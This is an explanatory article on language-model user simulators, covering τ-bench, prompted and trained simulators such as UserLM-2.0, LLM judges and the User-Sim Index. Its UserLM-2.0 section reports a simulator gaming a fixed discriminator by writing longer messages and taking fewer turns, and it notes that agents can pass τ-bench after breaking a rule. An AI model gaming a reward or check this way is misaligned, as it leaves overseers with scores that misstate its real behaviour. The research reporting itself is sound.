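# User simulation with language models, and user-turn generation as a probe of the model itself

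## What is a user simulator, and how does a model come to write the user's turn?

A user simulator is a program that stands in for the human user in a conversation with an assistant. Developers need simulators because testing or training an assistant can take thousands of conversations, and recruiting people for them is slow and expensive. In most current simulators, a large language model (LLM) writes the user's messages, and it is often the same kind of model as the one being tested. Researchers usually call an assistant an agent when it can also use tools, for instance to look up a booking or issue a refund.

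*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the arrangement with a short airline exchange. A customer asks to change a flight. The agent looks up the reservation, finds a basic economy ticket and explains that the airline does not allow changes to it. Since the customer booked less than 24 hours ago, the agent offers to cancel the reservation and book a new flight. A language model, writing as the customer, answers, "Oh… In that case just cancel it."

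To judge whether the simulated customer's line is realistic, we can compare its length, its hesitation and the choice it makes with what real customers write. We can also test the model itself by having it write both the agent's offer and the customer's next line, then checking whether it anticipated how a customer would react to the offer. A line can be realistic without showing this anticipation. For example, real customers do ignore offers and repeat their original request, but when the simulated customer does so, the repetition gives no sign that the model took its own answer into account.

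### From dialogue acts to language models

Researchers in spoken dialogue built user simulators well before language models could hold a conversation. They wanted to evaluate dialogue systems and, soon after, to train them by reinforcement learning, which needs far more conversations than a laboratory can record. In 1997 Wieland Eckert, Esther Levin and Roberto Pieraccini proposed a statistical simulator that drew the user's next act from a probability table, P(user act | system act). An act was a label for a move, such as informing the system of a destination, rather than a sentence. The table was easy to estimate from recordings, but the simulator had no goal, so the simulated customer could ask for San Francisco in one turn and Los Angeles in the next. Jost Schatzmann and colleagues surveyed the statistical methods in 2006 and published the agenda-based simulator in 2007. It has a fixed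 goal, consisting of constraints (the flight must leave the same day) and requests (what does it cost?), and an agenda, a stack of acts the user still has to perform. Each system message pushes new acts onto the stack, and each user turn takes one or more off the top. In the airline exchange, the agent's offer would push an acceptance or a refusal onto the stack, ahead of whatever the customer had planned to say.

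An agenda keeps a simulated user consistent, but someone has to write the acts and rules for every new domain. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces the move from such rule-based and statistical models to simulators built on LLMs, which are now used in tests of customer service, software engineering, clinical diagnosis and social interaction. A paragraph of plain English replaces the hand-built agenda, and the model words the request differently on each run. Zhou and colleagues also note that these simulators now often rate the agent afterwards, as well as writing the user's turns. However, an agenda-based simulator could not lose its goal, because the goal was stored in a data structure, whereas a language model has to follow an instruction over many turns and may fail to.

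### Chat templates, role headers and the training loss

A language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This process doesn't distinguish between speakers, so developers write every conversation in a fixed format called the chat template. Each message opens with a role header, a marker that names the message's role as system (for standing instructions), user or assistant. In Meta's Llama models, the header is the role's name between two special tokens. When a person writes to a chatbot, the software puts the message in the user format, adds an assistant header, and lets the model continue until it produces a token that ends the message. If the software added a user header instead, the model would write a user message, though ordinary chat services have no reason to do this.

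Models learn the template in post-training, the stages after general pre-training that turn a predictor of text into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, one of those stages, the model processes example conversations, and the training procedure reduces a loss, the negative log-probability that the model gave to each correct next token. A common practice is to count the assistant's tokens only:

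L = − Σ m_t · log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where m_t is 1 for a token inside an assistant message and 0 for any other. Practitioners call this loss masking. Under such a mask, a model training on the airline exchange would use the customer's "just cancel it" as context for the agent's next step, but would receive no correction for having expected a different reply. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, applied a mask of this sort when they fine-tuned a small model for better collaboration with users.

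A model can write a customer's line even if fine-tuning never scored one, because pre-training text contains forum threads, interviews and plays. But masked fine-tuning does not directly train the model on the text that follows a user header, and neither does reinforcement learning that scores only the assistant's answers. Training recipes differ, and developers do not always publish theirs, so a poor user turn is weak evidence about whether a particular model was trained with a mask.

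### Three ways to get the customer's next line

Suppose that the agent has just offered to cancel and rebook, and that someone wants a language model to supply the customer's reply.

The predominant method, according to *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), is to prompt an ordinary assistant model to play a user. This is called a prompted simulator. In the airline example, the system prompt gives the customer's user ID, the wish to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day, a fallback if the airline refuses, and a concise manner. Other prompts include more instructions about the role itself. One in *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) tells the model not to break character or acknowledge that it is an AI.

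A prompted simulator usually writes in the assistant's slot. Chat interfaces to commercial models return assistant messages, so the software swaps the roles. It shows the agent's messages to the simulator as user messages and records the simulator's own earlier lines as assistant messages. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (2023) includes a prompt for a simulated language student in which the tutor's request for a translation is a user message and the student's reply is an assistant message. The source code in LangWatch's *Module scenario.user_simulator_agent*, part of a commercial toolkit for testing agents, swaps the roles in the same way. For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues give GPT-4 a system prompt and the full conversation history, from which it writes the next customer message; a chat model like GPT-4 returns this as an assistant message. Another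 method avoids the swap by pasting the conversation into a single prompt, though the model still answers as an assistant that has been given a writing task. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) includes a template of this type, which supplies the goal, the user's demographics and the transcript, and asks for only the next user message.

The instruction to be a customer thus competes with a header under which the model has learned to help. *ToolSandbox* (2024), a benchmark for tool use, reports that its simulator had trouble with role reversal. Calling the agent "User B", as if two users were talking, gave better results, but the paper includes an example in which the simulator still took on the assistant's role. LangWatch's documentation describes role reversal as a workaround for models' bias towards the assistant role. The two accounts are compatible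 because software can put the customer's lines where the model is used to writing, but the model still has to write as a customer instead of helping.

A trained user model is a language model fine-tuned on user turns. Naous and colleagues took real conversations between people and ChatGPT and trained a model to predict the person's next message from a summary of what that person wanted and the conversation so far. In the airline case, the model would be given the intent (to change a flight) and the exchange so far, and it would write the reply under a user header. Both the header and the training now lead the model to write as a user. However, its weights are no longer those of any assistant, so its reply reflects the people in the training data and carries no information about the agent that made the offer.

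Shekkizhar and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and don't instruct it to play anyone. They open a user header after the assistant's answer and let the same model continue. In their notation, u = M_θ([q; a]), where q is the user's query, a is the assistant's answer, θ is the unchanged weights and u is the generated user turn. Applied to the airline exchange, this user-turn probe would give the model the customer's request, the agent's offer and an open user header, but no goal or persona. If the continuation took up the offer, that would be evidence that training had shaped the model to anticipate a reaction, but not if it merely restated the request or carried on in the agent's voice. Shekkizhar and colleagues state that user simulation is not their focus.

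### The loop in τ-bench

Most of the evidence on prompted simulators in agent testing comes from τ-bench or its descendants. The name stands for tool-agent-user interaction, and the company Sierra maintains the benchmark. The original version has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Each task gives the simulator a written instruction that the agent never sees. The agent has a policy document and tools that read from or write to a database. The simulator sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. The two exchange messages until the simulator sends a stop signal.

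A program then scores the episode by comparing the final database with the one correct outcome and checking that the agent's messages contained any information the customer had asked for. The reward is the product of the two checks, so failing either gives zero. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only one of these, the customer prefers whichever saves more money and wants to hear both amounts. The agent succeeds if it returns the bottle, makes no other change to the database, and mentions $54.04 and $41.64. This scoring works only if the instruction leaves a single acceptable outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and rewrote instructions until they found no ambiguity, with more than 40 trials for each retail task. They acknowledge that an agent can still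 pass after breaking a rule, for example by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

Since customers word the same problem in many ways, Yao and colleagues also measure consistency. Their metric pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k independent runs of a task. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs. With six successes in eight runs, pass^1 is 0.75 and pass^2 is 15/28, or about 0.54. GPT-4o, a leading model when the benchmark appeared in 2024, solved about 61 percent of retail tasks at k = 1 but only about 25 percent at k = 8. The instruction and the database rules stay the same across runs, and the variation comes from sampling both speakers' messages. pass^k therefore partly measures how much the simulator varies and how well the agent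 handles that variation.

In the original benchmark, the simulated customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lets the customer act as well. It adds a telecom domain in which the customer has a simulated phone and 30 tools, half for reading the phone's status and half for changing it. In a simple problem, a function first switches airplane mode on. The agent cannot touch the phone, so it has to work out the cause and ask the customer to change the setting. The simulator then calls the corresponding tool, and a final function checks whether the phone has service. Barres and colleagues combined small problems like this into 2,285 tasks and selected 114 for the benchmark. Formally, the set-up is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which two players act on a shared world and each observes only part of it.

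The design lets researchers separate an agent's reasoning from its handling of the customer. Barres and colleagues ran the telecom tasks once with the agent controlling every tool and once with the customer operating the phone. When the customer operated the phone, the success rate dropped by 18 percent for GPT-4.1 and by 25 percent for o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of guiding a user. The simulator may cause some of it, since a simulated customer who misreads instructions would also lower the success rate.

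Barres and colleagues also had two annotators review each conversation in a sample, and they found simulator errors in 40 percent of retail conversations, 47 percent of airline conversations and 16 percent of telecom conversations. They attribute the lower telecom rate to the phone, because a simulator that can read a status bar does not have to invent what the bar shows. There is good evidence that telecom has fewer errors overall than retail, with 8 faulty conversations out of 50 against 20 out of 50. For errors serious enough to prevent a solution, the counts are 3 and 6, too few to tell the two domains apart. The domains also differ in more than the phone, and the comparison did not include retail customers with tools, so it cannot isolate the phone's effect.

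Sierra's *tau3-bench*, a later version of τ-bench, has 375 tasks and adds a banking domain. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, lists defects that remained in τ-bench after revisions, including tasks that no agent can solve and tasks without a fixed correct outcome. An agent can fail these tasks no matter what the simulated customer writes.

### Judges, agreement and temperature

Researchers either ask people or use an LLM judge to assess whether a customer's line sounds natural or reacts to the agent's offer, which a database check cannot measure. An LLM judge is a language model that receives the conversation with a set of criteria and returns a label or a score. It can label thousands of turns cheaply, but it can make systematic errors, so researchers compare a sample of its labels with human ones.

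The raw rate of agreement misleads when one label is rare. Suppose that a judge and a person each mark 10 percent of user turns as real reactions, and that they agree on 90 percent of all turns. If both had assigned their labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Here κ is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, which is much less impressive than 90 percent. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For the judge in their probe, Shekkizhar and colleagues report a κ of 0.726 against human annotators, which falls in the range that a common convention labels substantial.

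Temperature (T) controls how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. The model gives every candidate token i a score z_i, and the software draws a token with probability proportional to exp(z_i / T). At T = 1 it samples from the model's own distribution, and lower values favour the most likely token more strongly. At T = 0, by convention, it always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. For example, after an open user header a model might give probability 0.7 to a token that begins a repetition of the customer's request and 0.3 to one that begins a reaction to the offer. Greedy decoding produces the repetition every time, so an experimenter who looked only at greedy output would conclude that the model never reacts to the offer. At T = 1 the reaction begins in about 30 runs out of 100, and at T = 0.5 in about 16.

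Temperature matters for simulators too. Barres and colleagues set it to 0 for both the agent and the simulated customer and ran each task four times. Their pass^k scores still fell as k rose, so the same task did not always end the same way even at temperature 0.

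## How are user simulators built from language models?

After choosing a model and a temperature, a developer can improve a prompted simulator only by rewriting its prompt. The prompt usually states a goal, often adds a persona, and may include rules on how much information to disclose at a time. Naous and colleagues wrote a typical prompt for their comparisons. In it, they remind the model that users make typos and tell it to spread the information over several turns, without overdoing any of this.

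These instructions have a limited effect. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) gave six assistant models a prompt of this kind and compared the results with real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. In their first message, people mentioned 56 percent of what they wanted, while GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro mentioned 70 to 77 percent. People used a median of 34 words for each thing they wanted, compared with 77 to 190 for the six models. In the airline exchange, a customer simulated by prompting would tend to open with the user ID, the new destination, the date and the fallback in one well-formed paragraph.

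Prompted models also sometimes fail to stay in the user's role. Naous and colleagues set up conversations in which the user asks a multiple-choice question and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, kept to its role in only 39 percent of cases and otherwise tried to answer its own question. Prompted models also rarely ended a conversation at the point where the real user had stopped. Newer models end more conversations, but the rate varies by model. In the test by Gul and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol ended about half of its conversations and Qwen3.5-9B ended 91 percent.

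A persona can make the customer less obliging, but models differ in how they act it out. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) call a model's tendency to exaggerate a short behavioural instruction "directive amplification". When the prompt described the customer as "extremely distraught", Llama 3-70b wrote sobs and other stage directions between asterisks, while GPT-4o wrote, "I'm really upset right now." GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with τ-bench's original instructions and 514 when the behavioural parts were removed. A benchmark score therefore depends partly on which model plays the customer.

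To measure the effect on agents, Zhu and colleagues removed the behavioural directives from the τ-bench instructions and kept the facts of each task. GPT-4.1 was the agent, and six models each played the customer. The agent's average success rate rose from 61.4 to 68.4 percent in retail but hardly changed in the airline domain. Zhu and colleagues conclude that hand-written directives create artificial difficulty. However, the largest gain, from 60.5 to 77.2 percent, came with GPT-4o as the customer, and GPT-4o had barely exaggerated. Some directives may have described a harder customer, who insists or holds something back, in which case removing them made the tasks easier as well as reducing the exaggeration.

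### Profiles and personas

Zhu and colleagues propose replacing invented personas with profiles of real people. They started with 3.2 million conversations from a later release of WildChat and kept 21,637 English conversations with GPT-4o, from 7,311 users. GPT-4o then read each user's conversations and wrote up to 15 instructions, each with examples from the user's messages. In one profile, an instruction to repeat words for emphasis comes with the quotation "the most the most famous food", which shows the simulator how strong the habit should be. Zhu and colleagues added whatever they could extract or infer about age, education and similar attributes, which gave them 7,275 profiles. The inferred attributes are the least reliable part, and were right 64 percent of the time when checked against users who had disclosed such details.

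In a test of the profiles, GPT-4o extracted the problem from a real conversation and then played a user with that problem, once with the real user's profile and once without it. GPT-4o also played the assistant. It then compared each simulated conversation with the real one and judged whether the two users matched on each of five dimensions. Across 600 conversations, the profiles raised the match rate from 24.2 to 45.3 percent.

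Most of the 24.2 percent comes from one dimension, technical knowledge, on which the users matched in 93 percent of cases with or without a profile. On the other four (temperament, writing style, ways of sharing information, and pacing), profiles raised the average from about 7 to about 33 percent, so about two in three comparisons still failed. Writing style remained the hardest, at 26 percent, because GPT-4o struggles to write messily even when explicitly prompted to.

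The test may also overstate how well the profiles work, because a profile draws on all of a user's conversations, which can include the one the simulator has to reproduce. Zhu and colleagues removed quotations of the test conversation from the profiles but kept the instructions. In 150 of the 600 cases, the user had contributed only one conversation, so they had to remove every quotation. GPT-4o had derived all of the instructions in those profiles from the same conversation it then had to imitate. The results are good evidence that a written profile can carry a person's style into a simulation, but weaker evidence that it predicts how the person would write on another occasion.

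Giving the simulated customer a randomly chosen profile, rather than no persona, also lowered GPT-4.1's average success rate by 3.2 points in the airline tasks and 3.5 in retail, although the rate rose with some simulator models. Zhu and colleagues regard this as a realistic stress test, but some of their examples suggest that the simulator was partly at fault. One customer had to cancel two reservations. The terse version wrote only "proceed with cancelling the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four, though a careful agent might have asked which ones the customer meant. Another customer was told to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but the hesitant version agreed to a cancellation at once. Here the simulator failed because it abandoned its task to stay in character. It sacrificed task fidelity, which is how correctly a simulator carries out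 its instructions, for naturalness, which is its resemblance to real users.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a way to automate the writing of personas. A Python program takes a task and produces several personas for it, each a block of instructions that goes at the end of the simulator's prompt. The task stays the same. An evolutionary search then improves the program. A language model edits the code, the new version writes personas, simulated customers with these personas talk to an agent, and the search keeps the versions with the best scores. The score is

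M = λ_h · H + λ_b · B, with λ_h + λ_b = 1.

Both terms use 19 features of the user's messages, such as the number of words per turn and how often the user pushes back. H, for human-likeness, is the average probability a trained classifier gives that the user is a real person. B, for coverage, is high when every real user has features similar to some persona's and every persona has features similar to some real user's. Without B, the search could settle on a single convincing type of customer, or on odd behaviour that the classifier mislabels as human.

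The search began with four general traits (terse, sceptical, frustrated and ambiguous) and arrived at much more concrete rules. Some evolved personas withhold the order number in the opening message, and others answer only one requested item at a time. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, M rose from 0.08 for the default simulator to 0.69, compared with 0.78 for real people. Sixteen annotators then judged 87 retail conversations without knowing who had written the user's side. They thought the customers with evolved personas were human 80.4 percent of the time, compared with 80.0 percent for real people and 46.5 percent for the default simulator.

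The classifier may be easier to pass than these figures suggest. On tasks from WildChat, the evolved personas had an H of 0.990, about the same as real people (0.989), but they scored only 49.7 out of 100 on a separate measure of behavioural similarity, compared with 81.4 for people. The classifier had learned to separate people from the default simulator, so a simulated user could score well by differing from that simulator without behaving like a person.

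Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, train the generator, the model that writes the user descriptions, and leave the simulator unchanged. The descriptions separate the task from the user's behaviour, so a developer can combine the same behaviour with a new task. The generator first describes the user in a real conversation, and a simulator acts on the description. A judge then explains where the simulated user departed from the real one, and the generator revises the description. Training teaches the generator to write the revised version at the first attempt. Even before this training, one round of feedback raised the fidelity score from 3.41 to 4.93 out of 10, and ten rounds raised it to 6.10. The simulator was the same throughout, so much of its error had come from gaps in the description.

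### Flipping the dialogue

All of these methods still use an assistant to play the user. To build their trained user model, Naous and colleagues took 384,336 English conversations from WildChat and split them by user, so that nobody's messages appeared in both the training and test data. A conversation with K turns gives K + 1 training examples. In K of them the model has to produce the user's next message, and in the last one a special token that ends the conversation. Flipping the dialogue reverses the usual loss mask, so only the user's tokens count toward the loss.

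Each example also includes an intent, which GPT-4o wrote after reading the conversation. Without an intent, a developer cannot direct the simulator towards a task, but a simulator given a complete specification just repeats it. Naous and colleagues therefore used intents that state only the overall goal, so the model supplies the wording and many of the details. To make UserLM-8B, they fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that had received only general pre-training. Starting from the assistant version worked less well.

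They first measured perplexity, which shows how unlikely a model finds a text:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})),

where N is the number of tokens in the real users' messages. Lower is better. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that did not contribute to the training, UserLM-8B had a perplexity of 7.4 and the assistant version of Llama 3 had 36.3. UserLM-8B also did better than prompted GPT-4o on six tests of conversational behaviour. Its opening messages varied more, it reworded the intent more freely, and it was better at ending conversations where real users had. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, gave its messages an average 80 percent probability of being human, against 90 percent for real users and 3 percent for GPT-4o. It stayed in the user's role in 94 percent of cases. When the assistant suggested a different topic, it kept to its original request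 in 95 percent of cases, against 71 percent for GPT-4o.

In the same tests, Naous and colleagues found that stronger assistants are not necessarily better simulators. GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini at ending conversations, staying in role and keeping to the request. At one point they also claim that better assistants make worse simulators, but they compared too few models to establish this. In newer results from Gul and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol sounded more natural than the cheaper GPT-5.6-Luna but conveyed less of the task.

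Naous and colleagues tested whether the choice of simulator matters by having GPT-4o solve 65 mathematics and programming tasks in conversation, ten times each. GPT-4o scored 74.6 percent when another copy of itself played the user and 57.4 percent when UserLM-8B did. The researchers interpret the lower score as a more realistic estimate. UserLM-8B did vary its pace and wording more, as real users do, but it also conveyed somewhat less of the required information than the GPT simulators and often added demands that were not in the task. Either problem could make an assistant fail even if it handles real users well. The experiment shows that the simulator changes the score, but it had no human users on these tasks, so it can't show which score is closer to the assistant's performance with real users.

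Later tests confirm that UserLM-8B has trouble with detailed tasks. Gul and colleagues divided each user's intent into sub-goals and found that UserLM-8B conveyed 88 percent of them when there was one and 47 percent when there were seven. It also scores low on the User-Sim Index, which Zhou and colleagues use to compare simulators with people. These findings are consistent with its good result on distracting suggestions, because a simulator can stay on topic without conveying every sub-goal.

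### Training on latent states

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *HumanLM* that imitation teaches a model the user's words but may miss what the user thinks. A person can express the same disagreement through sarcasm or a blunt "bad idea". HumanLM therefore learns to describe the latent (unstated) state behind a response: belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and manner of communication. During training, a judge compares these descriptions and the model's responses with what the real person wrote, and reinforcement learning rewards agreement. Across six datasets, including book reviews and comments on news videos, HumanLM scored on average 16.3 percent higher, in relative terms, than the best alternative. On conversations with AI assistants, the improvement was only 4.3 percent.

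In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to such conversations. Their simulator writes a private thought and a rating of the assistant's answer before each user message. Because chat logs don't contain private thoughts, Gemini 3.1 Pro generated them for the training data. The resulting models predicted real messages slightly better than models without this step, but were slightly worse at criticising the assistant when real users did.

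### UserLM-2.0

UserLM-2.0, the simulator that Gul and colleagues trained and released, aims to keep the naturalness of a trained user model and restore the task fidelity of a prompted one. Training has two stages. The first is fine-tuning on user turns, much as for UserLM-8B, with multi-turn conversations from the larger release of WildChat. In the second, reinforcement learning, the simulator holds whole conversations with an assistant, Qwen3.5-9B, and receives a reward for each:

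r = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its intent word for word, repeats an earlier message, or starts writing the assistant's part, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of sub-goals that the simulator conveyed, according to an LLM judge. Naturalness is scored with a discriminator, a small classifier that separates real from simulated users. It is 1 if the discriminator gives the conversation a probability of at least 0.5 of being real, and 0 otherwise. Termination is 0.2 if the simulator ends the conversation after conveying every sub-goal, −0.2 if it ends too early, and 0 if it never ends.

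Suppose an intent has four sub-goals. In one conversation, the simulator conveys three of them, sounds real to the discriminator, and stops too early. Its reward is 1 × (0.75 + 1 − 0.2) = 1.55. A second conversation conveys all four, sounds real and ends properly, for 1 × (1 + 1 + 0.2) = 2.2. A third does the same but sounds artificial, for 1 × (1 + 0 + 0.2) = 1.2. In a fourth, the simulator copies the intent and receives 0, whatever else it does. The training algorithm compares conversations that share an intent, in groups of eight, and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If these four formed a group, the average would be about 1.24, so training would favour the first two, even though the first is incomplete and the third, which sounds artificial, is complete.

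A simulator given a list of sub-goals could reach full coverage by paraphrasing the list in its first message. Gul and colleagues therefore give the simulator only an abstract version of the intent, and give the judge a fuller version that includes the sub-goals. The simulator has to develop the general goal into specific requests, because paraphrasing its instructions would cover few of the sub-goals. Another model rewrites the sub-goals so that a user could plausibly arrive at them from the abstract intent alone.

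A simulator can learn to exploit a fixed discriminator. When Gul and colleagues trained one this way, it earned the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing longer messages and taking fewer turns. For UserLM-2.0, they retrain the discriminator every 25 steps so that it can detect the simulator's newest exploits. They use real conversations and simulator output, with half of the output recent and half from earlier in training. The method borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator and a classifier train against each other. With the fixed discriminator, only 11.3 percent of the final simulator's conversations passed the naturalness test. With an LLM judge in its place, 14.0 or 24.5 percent passed, depending on the prompt. All three figures are lower than the 42.0 percent that Gul and colleagues obtained with no naturalness reward.

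In the tests, each simulator held four conversations for each of 2,000 intents, which had one to seven sub-goals each. A conversation counts as valid if it passes the quality check, ends, covers at least 80 percent of the sub-goals, and passes the naturalness test. The naturalness test uses three detectors: a classifier trained separately for each simulator, a general classifier trained on the output of all the simulators, and Pangram. Each detector gives a score from 0 to 100 percent, and a conversation passes if at least one score reaches 50 percent. The strongest earlier simulator was SFTUser-14B, a fine-tuned model from another group.

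| User | Sub-goals covered (%) | Mean score, specific detector | Mean score, general detector | Mean score, Pangram | Passes at least one (%) | Valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2 | 12.7 | 23.9 | 40.2 | 50.2 | 13.0 |
| SFTUser-14B | 60.7 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 32.0 | 40.9 | 14.1 |
| UserLM-2.0 after fine-tuning only | 76.0 | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 68.2 | 27.8 |
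| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0 | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 | 71.8 | 46.2 |
| Real people | 96.0 | 96.4 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 100.0 | 80.2 |

UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2 percent of the time, more than three times the rate of SFTUser-14B. Fine-tuning alone brought it to twice SFTUser-14B's rate, and reinforcement learning added another 18.4 points. UserLM-2.0's naturalness pass rate was 71.8 percent, compared with 10.2 percent for prompted GPT-5.6-Sol, although the two differ much less in how much of the task they convey.

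The pass rates depend heavily on the rule that passing one detector is enough. Between the two stages of training, the average score fell from 25.3 to 9.4 on the specific detector and from 50.7 to 36.1 on the general detector. It rose only on Pangram, but the pass rate still went up slightly. The drops on two of the three detectors suggest that reinforcement learning sacrificed some naturalness, although Gul and colleagues conclude that it improved task fidelity without doing so.

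A stricter rule would also lower the headline figure. The specific detector's scores for UserLM-2.0 average 9.4, so at most 18.8 percent of its conversations can have scored 50 or more. If a conversation had to pass all three detectors, no more than 18.8 percent could be valid, instead of 46.2 percent. Some real conversations would fail too, because the general detector and Pangram give real people only about 85 on average. UserLM-2.0's advantage over prompted models doesn't depend on the rule, since it scores much higher than GPT-5.6-Sol on every detector, but the exact size of its lead over other trained simulators does depend on it.

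In further experiments, a simulator trained without the naturalness reward covered 90.4 percent of the sub-goals, but only 20.7 percent of its conversations were valid. When the coverage and termination rewards were removed instead, 81.2 percent of conversations passed as natural and 19.0 percent were valid. This second simulator still covered 89.8 percent of the sub-goals. Gul and colleagues explain that the discriminator is also given the user's intent, so it can learn that real users pursue theirs to the end. The simulator mostly failed at ending the conversation, which it did only 30 percent of the time. A discriminator that is given the task can therefore encourage both naturalness and some aspects of task fidelity.

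Real users' conversations met the criteria 80.2 percent of the time, still more often than UserLM-2.0's. (The criteria therefore reject some genuine behaviour.) The simulator falls behind as tasks become more complex. With one sub-goal, 91 percent of its conversations were valid, slightly more than for people, but with seven sub-goals only 13 percent were valid, compared with 82 percent for people. UserLM-2.0 repeated itself about as often as people do, but it used 59 words per sub-goal, while they used 34.

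Gul and colleagues trained and tested UserLM-2.0 only on chatbot conversations without tools, always with Qwen3.5-9B as the assistant. The sub-goals were general enough for a simulator to infer them. A high coverage score in this test doesn't show that UserLM-2.0 could play the customer in the airline exchange, who has to give the correct user ID and accept only the agreed fallback.

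## How far do simulated users differ from real people?

The most direct way to check a simulated customer is to have people do its job and change nothing else. Zhou and colleagues did this for all 165 tasks of the original τ-bench. They recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant read the instruction normally given to the simulator, then chatted with the agent as that customer. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. Thirty-one language models also played the customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so consistent differences in the results should come from the user's side.

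People differ from one another too, so Zhou and colleagues also compared the three groups of participants with each other, which gives a realistic upper limit on how closely a simulator can be expected to match people. They call the distance between simulators and people the sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics, where robots trained in simulation often fail in the physical world.

### The User-Sim Index

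The comparison covers four dimensions of behaviour, each made up of features that a program can count in the customer's messages. Communication style includes message length, the share of messages with three words or fewer, and the rates of polite words, dashes and bare acknowledgements. Information pattern covers how much customers disclose and when, including the number of identifiers (such as order numbers and email addresses) per message and the share of the customer's words that come in the first two messages. Clarification includes expressions of doubt or certainty, pushback and questions. Error reaction includes emotional language, accusations and pivots, in which the customer changes strategy or asks for something else.

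For each feature m, a Dice score compares the simulator's average M_m with the human average H_m:

Dice_m = 100 × 2 · min(M_m, H_m) / (M_m + H_m).

GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0 percent of its messages, while people used them in 15.3 percent. The score for this feature is twice the human rate divided by the sum of the two rates, multiplied by 100. That is 100 × 30.6/64.3, or about 47.6. Identical rates would give 100. A dimension's score is the average of its features' scores.

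The Dice score depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so a tiny difference in a rare behaviour can lower it more than a large difference in a common one. On a subset of 50 tasks, people asked a clarifying question in 0.8 percent of their messages, while GPT-5-mini's rate rounded to zero. The Dice score is close to 0 even though the rates differ by less than one percentage point.

Two further components concern the agent. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the agent's success rate with a simulator differs from its success rate with people. It groups the tasks into bins by difficulty and averages the differences:

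ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |p_sim(b) − p_human(b)|,

where n_b is the number of tasks in bin b, N is the total, and p_sim and p_human are the success rates. Because of the absolute values, an overestimate on easy tasks can't cancel an underestimate on hard ones. The last component, Eval, comes from a survey that participants completed after each conversation. It asked whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient and human-like it was, and whether they would use it again. With all ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Eval is 100 × (1 − the mean absolute difference between the model's ratings and people's).

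The User-Sim Index (USI) is the average of the six components:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6,

where D1 to D4 are the four behavioural scores. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator, this is (45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3) / 6, or 76.0. People score 92.7.

| User | Style (D1) | Information (D2) | Clarification (D3) | Error reaction (D4) | ECE | Eval | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
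| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 0.119 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 0.111 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 0.096 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 0.140 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Claude-Opus-4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 0.139 | 73.4 | 59.2 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 0.192 | 61.6 | 46.9 |
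| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 0.081 | 97.4 | 92.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 scores 16.7 points below people on the index. About two-fifths of that gap comes from communication style and almost a quarter from the survey ratings, while calibration error (ECE) contributes very little. A developer who only wants a realistic success rate would therefore learn more from the ECE than from the index. Zhou and colleagues also published a second set of calibration errors. With these, people score 92.9, GPT-5.1 drops from 73.5 to 70.9, and DeepSeek-V3.1 stays at 76.0.

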